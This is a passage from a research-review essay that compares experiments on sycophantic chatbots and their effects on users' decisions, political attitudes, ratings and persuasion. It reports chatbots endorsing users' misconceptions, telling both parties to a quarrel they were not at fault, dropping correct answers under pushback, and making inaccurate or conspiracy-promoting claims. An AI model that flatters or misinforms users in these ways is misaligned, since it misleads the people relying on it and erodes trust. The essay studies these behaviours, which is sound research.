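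The second row resembles the experiment's more sycophantic condition, in which extra slant cancelled the benefit of the information. But the last row is a problem for this explanation, because Dana and Eli end up closer together even though they believe everything the chatbot tells them. This happens because its flattering advice is less extreme than their own views. In this model, even users who trust the chatbot completely converge as long as the slant is less than half the gap between them.

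Convergence therefore shows that the advice contained something useful, but not that anybody discounted the flattery. The response to added sycophancy doesn't show this either, since both trusting and sceptical users would react to slant they didn't expect. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't measure how much slant people expected. Researchers could test the explanation by showing people identical advice and telling some of them that the chatbot leans towards its users and others that it doesn't. If people discount flattery, the first group should move less towards the advice.

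The evidence that people used the information is better. Within the default chats, choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations, stated more facts or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. Supporting and opposing considerations had roughly equal and opposite associations with people's choices. Of three measures of sycophancy compared together, the share of supporting considerations predicted choices best and flattery worst. These are correlations, and people who were open to changing their minds may have prompted different replies from the chatbot.

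In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some users spiralled into false beliefs even though they knew about sycophancy. This seems to contradict the discounting model, but those users had to work out from the replies how sycophantic their chatbot was, and some guessed wrong. The two models also measure different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann's users discount correctly on average, but a few could still be badly misled while barely changing the average effect on choices.

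### Why other experiments found harm

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from what each chatbot was up against. The main comparisons were:

| Experiment | Comparison | What people had at stake | What they could learn from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Small sums of money in most tasks | Calculations, facts and considerations they had missed |
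| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | A chatbot that condemned the user | Their view of their own conduct in a real quarrel | How the other person might see it, but no independent account of events |
| Batista and Griffiths, number rule | Randomly chosen examples | Little, since pay didn't depend on the answer | Whether their guess survived a fair test |

Even in Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, the choice of comparison could have reversed the main conclusion. Compared with the no-chat group, the default chatbot brought people closer together, and the more sycophantic one left them roughly where they were. Without that group, the experiment would have shown only that the more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the default one, and a reader could easily have concluded that sycophantic chatbots drive people apart.

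The quarrel experiment by Cheng and colleagues lacks a no-advice group, so the condemning chatbot could account for much of the difference. Rathje and colleagues' political experiment comes closer to having one, because its control group chatted about pets.

In the number-rule experiment, people who saw random examples found the rule far more often than people who used a default chatbot. But the experiment had no group that tried to find the rule without further examples. Such a group would have had no evidence beyond 2, 4, 6, so the default chatbot may have failed to help people find the rule rather than made them worse at it. It did make them slightly more confident without good reason.

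These results are compatible, because a default chatbot can be better than no advice and worse than impartial advice. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test an impartial chatbot, so they can't show how much more people would have learned from one. People converged more in chats that included more opposing considerations, which suggests that sycophancy limited what they learned even where the chatbot helped overall.

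What people could learn from the chatbot probably matters as much as the comparison group. In many of the economic tasks, the chatbot could do arithmetic that was correct regardless of which answer the user favored. In a quarrel, it usually has only one side's account. It can suggest how the other person might feel, but it can't check what happened, and if it simply agrees, a user who discounts the flattery may learn little.

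A few dollars gave people a reason to get the economic decisions right, and most had little reason to prefer a particular answer to a tax problem. But someone who has hurt a friend may badly want to hear that it wasn't their fault. The discounting model leaves out this desire, because its users care only about making the best choice.

### Decisions the experiment leaves out

No task involved a participant's own relationships, health or political identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views in such areas. The eight tasks with a moral element, such as the dictator game, come closest to a personal dispute. In these tasks, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07. This result does not differ significantly from the result for the other tasks, so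 the moral tasks may not be unusual, but they provide only weak evidence that convergence would extend to personal disputes.

The experiment also can't show what happens over months. The average chat lasted three minutes, and people made their decisions right afterwards. The effect stayed about the same across the ten tasks, but each conversation was about a new subject. Someone who talks to a chatbot about the same grievance every evening gives it many chances to repeat its slant, and may hear fewer and fewer things they don't already believe.

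## Do people rate validating chatbots more highly?

All three views depend partly on how people rate chatbots that agree with them. If users rate validating chatbots more highly, developers have a reason to build chatbots that leave people overconfident. If users recognize flattery as insincere, they may not want more of it. If courtesy is enough to make people feel heard, a polite chatbot could disagree with them without losing their approval.

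People might rate a chatbot lower for challenging them, yet not want more validation than default chatbots already give. Most experiments test only one of these two reactions. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an approving chatbot to one that condemned them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot to a default one, but they did not test a chatbot that disagreed. Naveed and Fain made both comparisons in one experiment and found that people rated the less agreeable chatbot lower but did not give higher ratings for added sycophancy.

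### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain made four "personas" from a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its instructions:

- The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. It also had to be respectful.
- The default persona had no added instructions.
- The mildly sycophantic persona had to agree first and raise any concerns gently.
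- The strongly sycophantic persona could never tell users they were wrong, and had to back down whenever they objected.

The researchers ran published tests on each persona before any participant talked to it. The table combines those scores with results from the later experiment. The rating differences for the two sycophantic personas are calculated from each one's published difference from the objective persona.

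| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general-knowledge questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct after a simulated user kept arguing | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a personal problem | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Told both sides of the same quarrel they weren't in the wrong | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Respect, compared with default (5-point scale) | −0.78 | – | −0.07 | +0.03 |
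| Satisfaction, compared with default (5-point scale) | −0.64 | – | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Discussions in which people changed their opinion | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions in which people lost confidence | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

The instructions hardly affected the model's knowledge, but they strongly affected whether it kept a correct answer. The default persona was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of opinion questions, its answers matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a piece of work, it gave more positive feedback in 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than either sycophantic persona.

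In the experiment, 200 Americans each discussed three proposals with one persona. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. Participants then rated how respectfully the chatbot had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were.

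People rated the objective persona lower than the other three on respect and satisfaction, and trusted it about half a point less than the default. These are sizeable differences on a 5-point scale, but the objective persona's average scores of 3.7 to 3.8 were well above the midpoint. Participants apparently found it acceptable but less pleasant.

Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the default. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 50 people. The published intervals suggest that the differences from the default are uncertain by roughly a quarter of a point either way, so extra sycophancy could have made people slightly more satisfied, or somewhat less, without the study detecting it. The default persona also averaged 4.4 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement.

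### What the ratings were reacting to

The objective persona differed from the others in more than its willingness to disagree. Its instructions also told it to skip unnecessary praise, be brief and point out flawed assumptions "even when not asked". Participants may have disliked the disagreement, the bluntness or the unrequested criticism, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

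The experiment also doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. It measured the model's accuracy under pressure on factual questions, but the ratings come from discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree, so nobody was asked to rate the strongly sycophantic persona after seeing it abandon a correct answer.

People changed their opinions about equally often with every persona, but counting changes ignores their direction, much as averaging the size of changes did in the gun-policy experiment. When Naveed and Fain measured direction relative to each proposal, they found that people who talked to the objective persona moved 0.36 points further towards opposing the proposals than people who talked to the default (95% interval 0.16 to 0.56). If most participants started out in favour, a chatbot that questioned their reasons would probably have this effect. People also moved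 away from the neutral midpoint in 19% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 26–28% for the others.

The odds of people becoming less sure of themselves were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the default. However, the interval runs from 2 to 14, and the overall difference between personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Average confidence rose across the experiment, by amounts that did not differ significantly between personas.

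In a second experiment, 198 other people drafted two emails, asked one of the personas for feedback and revised their drafts. One email complained about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. The experiment did not measure what people thought of the chatbot. People who used the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by another model.

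Nearly two thirds of these participants described their English writing as advanced, so the task may have been too easy for honest criticism to help much. Still, a less sycophantic assistant doesn't automatically produce better work, and users who rate one lower aren't necessarily rejecting something that would have helped them.

### Flattery can make agreement look fake

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o, which varied praise and agreement separately. Every version began with a balanced overview and then asked for the person's opinion. Two versions then argued only for the side the person favoured, and the other two kept presenting both sides. One version in each pair praised the user, and the other kept a neutral tone.

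Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, by answering questions such as whether its messages felt insincere. The averages on a 7-point scale were:

| | Took the user's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement and compliments each seemed more genuine without the other. In written comments, 26 people who got both expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Some people who got agreement in a neutral tone took it as a compliment to their reasoning. One noticed that the chatbot was agreeing but attributed this to "making good points about the future of driverless cars".

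If this pattern holds, the sycophancy users complain about may be a smaller problem than the kind they don't notice. A developer could remove the effusive praise, see trust rise, and end up with a chatbot that takes the user's side just as often but more convincingly.

The evidence for the pattern is thin, though. The result would pass the usual 5% significance threshold but not a 1% threshold (p = 0.033), and each group had only about 56 people. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the praising versions 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary, encouraging and similar qualities, and the neutral versions 4.81. It would be odd for such a small perceived difference to reverse the effect of agreement. Sun and Wang's conclusion about trust is even less direct, because it comes from a statistical model in which agreement affects trust through authenticity.

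Their other results show why flattery can still help a chatbot. People who talked to a chatbot that took their side felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws in its replies. Praise made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, and people who felt that presence trusted it more. Flattery may therefore increase trust by making a chatbot seem warm, but also reduce it by making the chatbot seem fake.

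### Which kinds of sycophancy people recognise

The Social Sycophancy Scale helps separate these reactions. Rehani and colleagues developed it by asking 877 people in three studies to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and describe how the chatbot behaved. The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

In the second and third studies, some chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. Readers could easily tell them apart. On 5-point scales, the sycophantic chatbots scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher on uncritical agreement and 1.3 to 1.7 higher on obsequiousness, but only 0.4 higher on excitement.

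Readers disliked some of the three kinds of behaviour more than others. The table gives the correlation between each kind and readers' opinions of the chatbot in each of the two studies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| | Example item | Trust in the chatbot | Intention to use it | Perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.34, 0.34 |
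| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Readers trusted chatbots less when they seemed to be flattering the user, and more when they seemed enthusiastic. Uncritical agreement made almost no difference to trust, even though readers easily spotted it and saw agreeable chatbots as more empathetic. The correlation between agreement and trust could be near zero because some readers liked agreement and others disliked it.

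These are correlations, and readers who already trusted a chatbot may have read its compliments more kindly. The bigger limitation is that the readers were judging other people's conversations, so the results show how people judge flattery aimed at someone else. An overall sycophancy score can also mislead a developer, because it adds together a behaviour people like and one they dislike.

### Users often miss it in their own conversations

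*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice sycophancy when it affects their own work. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning models, programs that learned from data to make predictions such as whether someone has a high income. They had planted four errors in each model. The students knew only the basics of machine learning, so they were likely to misdiagnose some of the errors.

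Each student repaired one model with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, without being told that the two differed. The procedure had four main steps:

1. The student looked at the code and wrote down some guesses about what was wrong.
2. The student rated how likely 12 statements about the task were to be true.
3. The student spent 10–15 minutes repairing the model with the chatbot's help. Behind the scenes, another language model compared the student's messages with the solutions and passed any misconceptions to the chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed them and the other version usually corrected them.
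4. The student rated the statements again, then rated the chatbot.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the performance gap between the faulty model and a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots about the same number of misconceived questions and relied on them to a similar degree. But they followed bad advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% of those with the other.

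Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none. Several who noticed a difference in the replies attributed it to their own questions. One thought their session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because they had asked uninformed questions.

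With 24 people, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences in ratings, of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the students may have slightly preferred one chatbot. The experiment shows how much harm a chatbot can do by endorsing mistakes it could have corrected. That harm is probably smaller in everyday use, because an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have access to the solutions and would miss some mistakes that the less sycophantic version caught.

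The students did rate the less sycophantic chatbot higher on three narrower questions: whether it had helped them consider alternative ideas, whether their model had improved, and how mentally engaged they had been. They could see their model's performance scores on screen, which probably helped them judge the improvement, but someone who asks a chatbot about a friendship has no such score to check.

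People may react more strongly when a sycophantic chatbot agrees with false statements. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people. When the chatbot agreed with factual errors, participants' actions showed trust in it only 58% of the time, and they said they trusted it less afterwards. In the control group, trust rose. Together with the debugging experiment, this suggests that users penalise sycophancy when they can tell that an answer is wrong. Novices often can't tell, and they also have the most misconceptions to correct.

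### Complaints and praise on Reddit

Outside experiments, many users notice sycophancy, and they disagree about whether it is bad. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched Reddit's largest ChatGPT community for words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, then read a selection closely.

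The mildest complaints were about wasted time. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, wanted to tell the chatbot to "Just answer the damn question directly." More serious complaints came from people who had relied on the praise. Someone running a start-up found that ChatGPT endorsed even deliberately bad business ideas. Another had been sure a project would succeed, but lost all motivation and abandoned the project after learning that the model tended to please people.

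Users also described how they caught the chatbot flattering them. Some proposed ideas they knew were flawed, or pretended to be a different person. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or asked it twice with different wording to see whether the answer changed. Some skipped over the compliments in its replies. To get franker replies, users asked neutral questions that didn't reveal what they hoped to hear, or saved standing instructions telling the chatbot to challenge their reasoning.

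Other people, often those dealing with trauma, poor mental health or loneliness, valued the same behaviour. Some said the chatbot's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. Much of what they valued may be validation in the narrow sense of acknowledging a feeling, which someone in distress could want while still wanting the truth about a business plan.

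Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy, 10% was positive, and another 8% was about custom instructions to reduce it. These figures don't reliably show how users in general feel about sycophancy. The researchers counted words from lists, so a sarcastic "wonderful, more praise" could count as positive. People who post about a chatbot's personality also tend to have strong opinions about it, and users who never noticed any flattery had no reason to post about it.

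### What a satisfaction rating can tell a developer

Satisfaction ratings are a reasonable measure of how a chatbot comes across. The low scores for Naveed and Fain's objective persona matter because people may stop using an assistant that seems disrespectful, however accurate it is. Ratings can also show when flattery is obvious enough to put people off.

Satisfaction ratings are much worse at showing whether the chatbot was right to agree. Naveed and Fain's default and strongly sycophantic personas got similar ratings, although the default kept 60% of its answers correct under pressure and the sycophantic one only 9%. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have had reason to reject the most accurate persona but not the least accurate one.

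It would help if developers asked users more specific questions. In the debugging experiment, answers to "Did it raise anything you hadn't considered?" differed between the two chatbots, while answers to "Was it helpful?" did not. Developers could also ask for a second rating later, once users have seen how the advice turned out. For questions with a known answer, they can check whether the chatbot corrects mistakes. Personal advice rarely has a known answer, but a developer can give the chatbot both sides of the same quarrel and see whether it tells each person they did nothing wrong. Naveed and Fain's default persona did so in a quarter of cases, which no single user could have noticed because each would have seen only one of the two replies.

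## Is it the tone or the content that changes attitudes?

When a chatbot takes someone's side in politics, it usually tells them that their view makes sense and gives them more reasons to hold it. Experiments that separate the two suggest that the reasons shift attitudes, while the approval mainly makes the chat more enjoyable. Results so far are similar for chatbots that argue against people. A blunt chatbot moderated opinions about as much as a courteous one, although the experiments were too small to rule out a useful advantage for courtesy.

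### Three experiments on political agreement

For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues asked 3,285 people for their position on a political issue and how certain they were of it. The participants then had a short conversation with a chatbot and answered again. The agreeing chatbot supported the person's views, while the challenging one had to question them and open the person up to other perspectives. Hedrih describes how the three experiments differed:

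| Experiment | People | Topics | Models | Chats compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Agreeing, challenging, default, pets |
| Second | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 | Agreeing, challenging, default, pets |
| Third | 1,183 | From the same four topics | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Agreeing and challenging, each with or without facts; pets |

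Chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 after an agreeing chat, while extremity fell by 2.28 points after a challenging one. These figures seem to come from the gun-control experiment. The changes are modest. On a 0–100 scale, a rise of 2.68 points would take someone from 70 to just under 73.

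People who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up about 5 points more extreme than those who talked to the challenging one. Measured against the pets chat, the agreeing chatbot accounted for slightly more than half of that gap. So, at least in politics, agreement itself makes people's views more extreme.

Rathje and colleagues also expected the default chatbot to make people more extreme, but it had no significant effect. Iyer concludes that the default model wasn't behaving sycophantically. That may be right, but the first experiment had about 270 people in each group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.24 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a small effect. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that a default chatbot can favour its users without moving their views further apart.

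People enjoyed the agreeing chatbots more than the challenging ones and chose to use them more often. They also saw the agreeing ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This counts somewhat against the view that users discount flattery, because someone who thinks a chatbot is impartial has little reason to correct for its choice of facts.

### Approval without facts

The third experiment tested whether the approval or the facts had made people more extreme. Some agreeing chatbots backed up the user's opinion with facts, and others just affirmed it. Some challenging chatbots gave facts for the other side, and others disagreed without giving any.

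When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to one that agreed with them ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to one that challenged them. Without facts, the two groups did not differ significantly. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation increased their enjoyment.

Users' attitudes became more extreme when the facts supported their view and less extreme when the facts opposed it, which suggests that people moved towards whichever evidence they received. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the chatbot's choice of examples kept people from finding the rule, but its flattery did not.

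The evidence that approval alone doesn't change attitudes is weaker than the evidence that facts do. The third experiment had five groups of about 240 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations between any two groups, but approval alone might have a smaller effect than that. A firm conclusion would also need a test of whether the gap between agreeing and challenging chatbots was significantly larger with facts than without.

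Alternatively, bare approval might make people more extreme, and bare disagreement might do the same by making them dig in. The two groups would then look alike even though both had moved. Comparing each group with the one that chatted about pets would settle whether this happened.

The experiment compared chatbots that took different sides, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that disagrees courteously affects users differently from one that makes the same case bluntly.

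### A firm opponent and an accepting one

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing courtesy. All their political chatbots argued against the participant and differed only in how they had instructions to do it. The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants rated their position on aid to Ukraine, the federal budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, using 11-point scales.
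2. They wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their answer was most extreme.
3. A computer randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o-mini, which they knew was an AI, and they sent it at least six messages.
4. They rated their positions again and answered questions about people who disagreed with them.

The firm chatbot avoided hedges and phrases that acknowledge the other person's view. The accepting one used both and asked questions, as an attentive listener would. A control group chatted pleasantly about firefighters. The first experiment had 508 Democrats and Republicans, and the second had 527 people chosen to match the American population in age, gender, race and ethnicity.

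Both political chatbots made people's views less extreme than the firefighter chat did. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations for the firm chatbot (95% interval 0.12 to 0.44) and 0.27 for the accepting one. The table gives the other comparisons, also in standard deviations, for the two experiments combined.

| Outcome | Accepting chatbot compared with firefighter chat | Accepting chatbot compared with firm chatbot |
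|---|---|---|
| Less extreme view on the issue | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | About 0 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
| Warmth towards people who disagree | 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.55 (0.39 to 0.71) |
| Better opinion of their character | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) |
| Willingness to talk to someone who disagrees | – | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.44) |
| Willingness to talk to the same chatbot again | – | 1.35 (1.17 to 1.53) |

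On this evidence, having a chatbot argue with them changed people's positions, and the chatbot's manner changed how they felt about their opponents. Part of the difference in warmth arose because the firm chatbot made people colder towards opponents. The figures imply that they felt roughly 0.3 standard deviations colder than after talking about firefighters, though their opinion of opponents' character was about the same.

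The questions may also have mattered. In the first experiment, Hruschka and Appel included a chatbot that used accepting language but did not listen actively. It left people warmer towards opponents than the firm chatbot did, but no warmer than the firefighter chat.

The shift in position was small, about 0.3 points on a scale that runs from 0 at the midpoint to 5 at either extreme. Extremity fell by about 0.6 points on average across everyone in the two experiments, including the control group, which must have moderated by roughly 0.4 points without hearing any arguments. The control group's shift is unsurprising because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, and people who give an unusually extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time. Without the firefighter chat as a control, the chatbots would have looked about twice as effective as they were.

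The first experiment alone did not find a significant effect on issue positions (p = 0.24), so the conclusion depends heavily on the second. A much smaller experiment, with 83 participants, gives some support. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% after a balanced one and 33% after one that reinforced their view. The difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not statistically significant.

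Courtesy may still affect persuasion, even though no difference was found between the firm and accepting styles. The interval allows an advantage of up to 0.20 standard deviations for the accepting chatbot, nearly three quarters of the effect of arguing at all. The chatbots also wrote their own arguments. If the accepting one used more of its words for acknowledgements and questions, and fewer for its case, than the firm one did, a weaker argument might have offset the benefit of courtesy.

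### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments have tested chatbots instructed to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

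The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, on a 0–100 scale, between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The main results were:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 with GPT-4o, +3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Picking the replies that a trained model predicts will persuade most, in open models | +2.3 |
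| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with just "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| The next-best strategy, compared with the same basic instruction | +1.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | +0.4 |

The instruction to use facts shifted attitudes by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two strategies that psychologists have recommended did significantly worse than the basic instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, a doorstep technique in which the campaigner asks about a person's experiences and listens without judging. Of the eight strategies, deep canvassing relies most on rapport.

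Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation to find out why facts worked. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all the randomised conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. This is good evidence that information matters, but the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also change how confident or organised a reply sounds. Similarly, deep canvassing may have done badly because listening left less room for argument, rather than because rapport itself did harm.

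Some of these factual claims were also inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. People apparently responded to how much evidence there seemed to be, rather than to the false claims in particular. Telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were not associated with extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

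These results may explain why evidence persuaded people no better than anger did in the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, where each participant read one short reply. At 0.3 points per claim, a sentence or two of evidence would move opinions by less than one point out of 100, probably too little for that experiment to detect. A chatbot that answers objections for nine minutes has far more chances to give evidence the person finds relevant.

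Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could become more persuasive than the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that this has now happened, in a comparison that included four world-champion debaters. Imitating a group's voice seems to help much less. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), an experiment with 4,955 people, messages that GPT-4 wrote in the language of a political party were no more persuasive overall than its ordinary messages.

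### Politeness in the election experiments

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for politeness. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations shifted preferences by about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. In Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelics, the effect was about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group, presumably because voters had less settled opinions on psychedelics than on Trump.

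The researchers then classified the chatbots' replies by which of 27 persuasion strategies they used. Conversations with more politeness, facts and personalised replies tended to be more persuasive. But this evidence is only correlational, as one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out. Participants who were friendly and open to persuasion might have drawn politer replies from the chatbot.

Two other reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, noted that the chatbots had instructions to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". If almost every reply was polite, the correlation only compares very polite conversations with slightly less polite ones, so it is weak evidence about the effect of rudeness. They also objected that the list of strategies mixed form with content. A chatbot can answer an objection in advance politely or impolitely, but the analysis treated "preemptive counter-argument"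 and "polite and civil" as strategies of the same kind. To find out which one persuades, researchers would have to vary form and content separately in an experiment.

### Conspiracy beliefs without the rapport

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether facts can change people's minds. Some psychologists think people believe in them because doing so meets a psychological need. If so, counterevidence would be almost useless, and a sympathetic listener might be more persuasive than an argument.

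Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that conversations in which a chatbot presented facts reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average. Each of the 2,190 participants discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the particular evidence they found convincing. But the chatbot may also have been courteous and built rapport, so the experiment couldn't show whether its evidence or its tone changed their minds.

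*Just the facts* reports a follow-up with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The chatbot still reduced belief when the researchers:

- told people that it was trying to change their minds
- asked people to debate it
- had it offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade
- had it keep its explanations short

The drop in belief disappeared only when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. People who felt persuaded also mostly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach, though people aren't always good at knowing what changed their minds.

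David Rand, one of the researchers, described a similar test in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). When the chatbot was told to skip the rapport and just give facts, it worked as well. Rand may have been talking about the same follow-up, so this shouldn't count as a separate replication.

The follow-up gives the strongest evidence that a chatbot needs facts to change a conspiracy belief, because the effect disappeared when the researchers removed them. It is weaker evidence about small benefits from rapport, because with about 160 people per version, it could reliably detect only differences between versions of about 0.31 standard deviations or more. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on people believing that a machine is objective, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people,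 found that it occurred even when people thought the AI was human.

The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and telling them to use only accurate information made them much less able to raise it. A chatbot that agrees with a conspiracy theorist and supplies apparent evidence is therefore likely to do more damage than one that offers only sympathy.

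### Could courtesy make unwelcome facts easier to accept?

Even if content matters most, courtesy could make people more receptive to it. Someone who feels attacked may focus on defending themselves and hardly consider the evidence. Reactance is psychologists' term for the resistance people feel when someone seems to be telling them what to do or think. An opponent who first acknowledges their view might provoke less reactance, making the same fact more persuasive.

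In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), which compared styles of chatbot feedback, participants called a direct chatbot "forceful", "rude" and "demanding", and one was surprised that it was "so bossy". Others said a polite chatbot made them more receptive to its suggestion or "open to listening". But people can feel open to an argument without accepting it, and many participants reacted to the polite chatbot with little enthusiasm.

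Hruschka and Appel found one way that courtesy might persuade people. The accepting chatbot raised people's intellectual humility, meaning their willingness to admit they might be wrong about the issue, by 0.26 standard deviations, and people with more humility moderated their views slightly more. But in the second experiment, the estimated effect through humility was only 0.04 points on the 0–5 scale, much smaller than the effect of arguing. The estimate also depends on the assumption that humility caused the moderation, but people might well have reported more humility because they had just changed their minds.

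Other results give the hypothesis little support. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm style did not detectably change how right people felt they were. Added flattery didn't make people more receptive in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment either. Their choices converged less, although the more flattering chatbot also raised fewer opposing considerations.

However, most of these experiments compared ordinary courtesy with something warmer. Chatbots are polite by default, so one that doesn't try to build rapport may still sound considerate. Hruschka and Appel's firm chatbot and the disrespectful replies that Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues tested were less courteous than that, but neither was detectably less persuasive than its courteous counterpart. If courtesy does make arguments more persuasive, its effect is probably smaller than that of the arguments themselves.

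Courtesy may matter more outside experiments, where people can end the conversation whenever they like. Hruschka and Appel's participants had to send six messages, so even those who disliked the firm chatbot heard its arguments. Participants given the firm chatbot were far less willing to talk to it again than those given the accepting one.

Suppose that facts shift the opinions of everyone who hears them by 4 points, whatever the tone, but 80% of people stay to hear a courteous chatbot and only 40% stay to hear a blunt one. The courteous chatbot would shift opinions by an average of 3.2 points and the blunt one by 1.6. Courtesy would double the average shift because twice as many people would hear the facts, even though it wouldn't make the facts more convincing.

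### A two-by-two test

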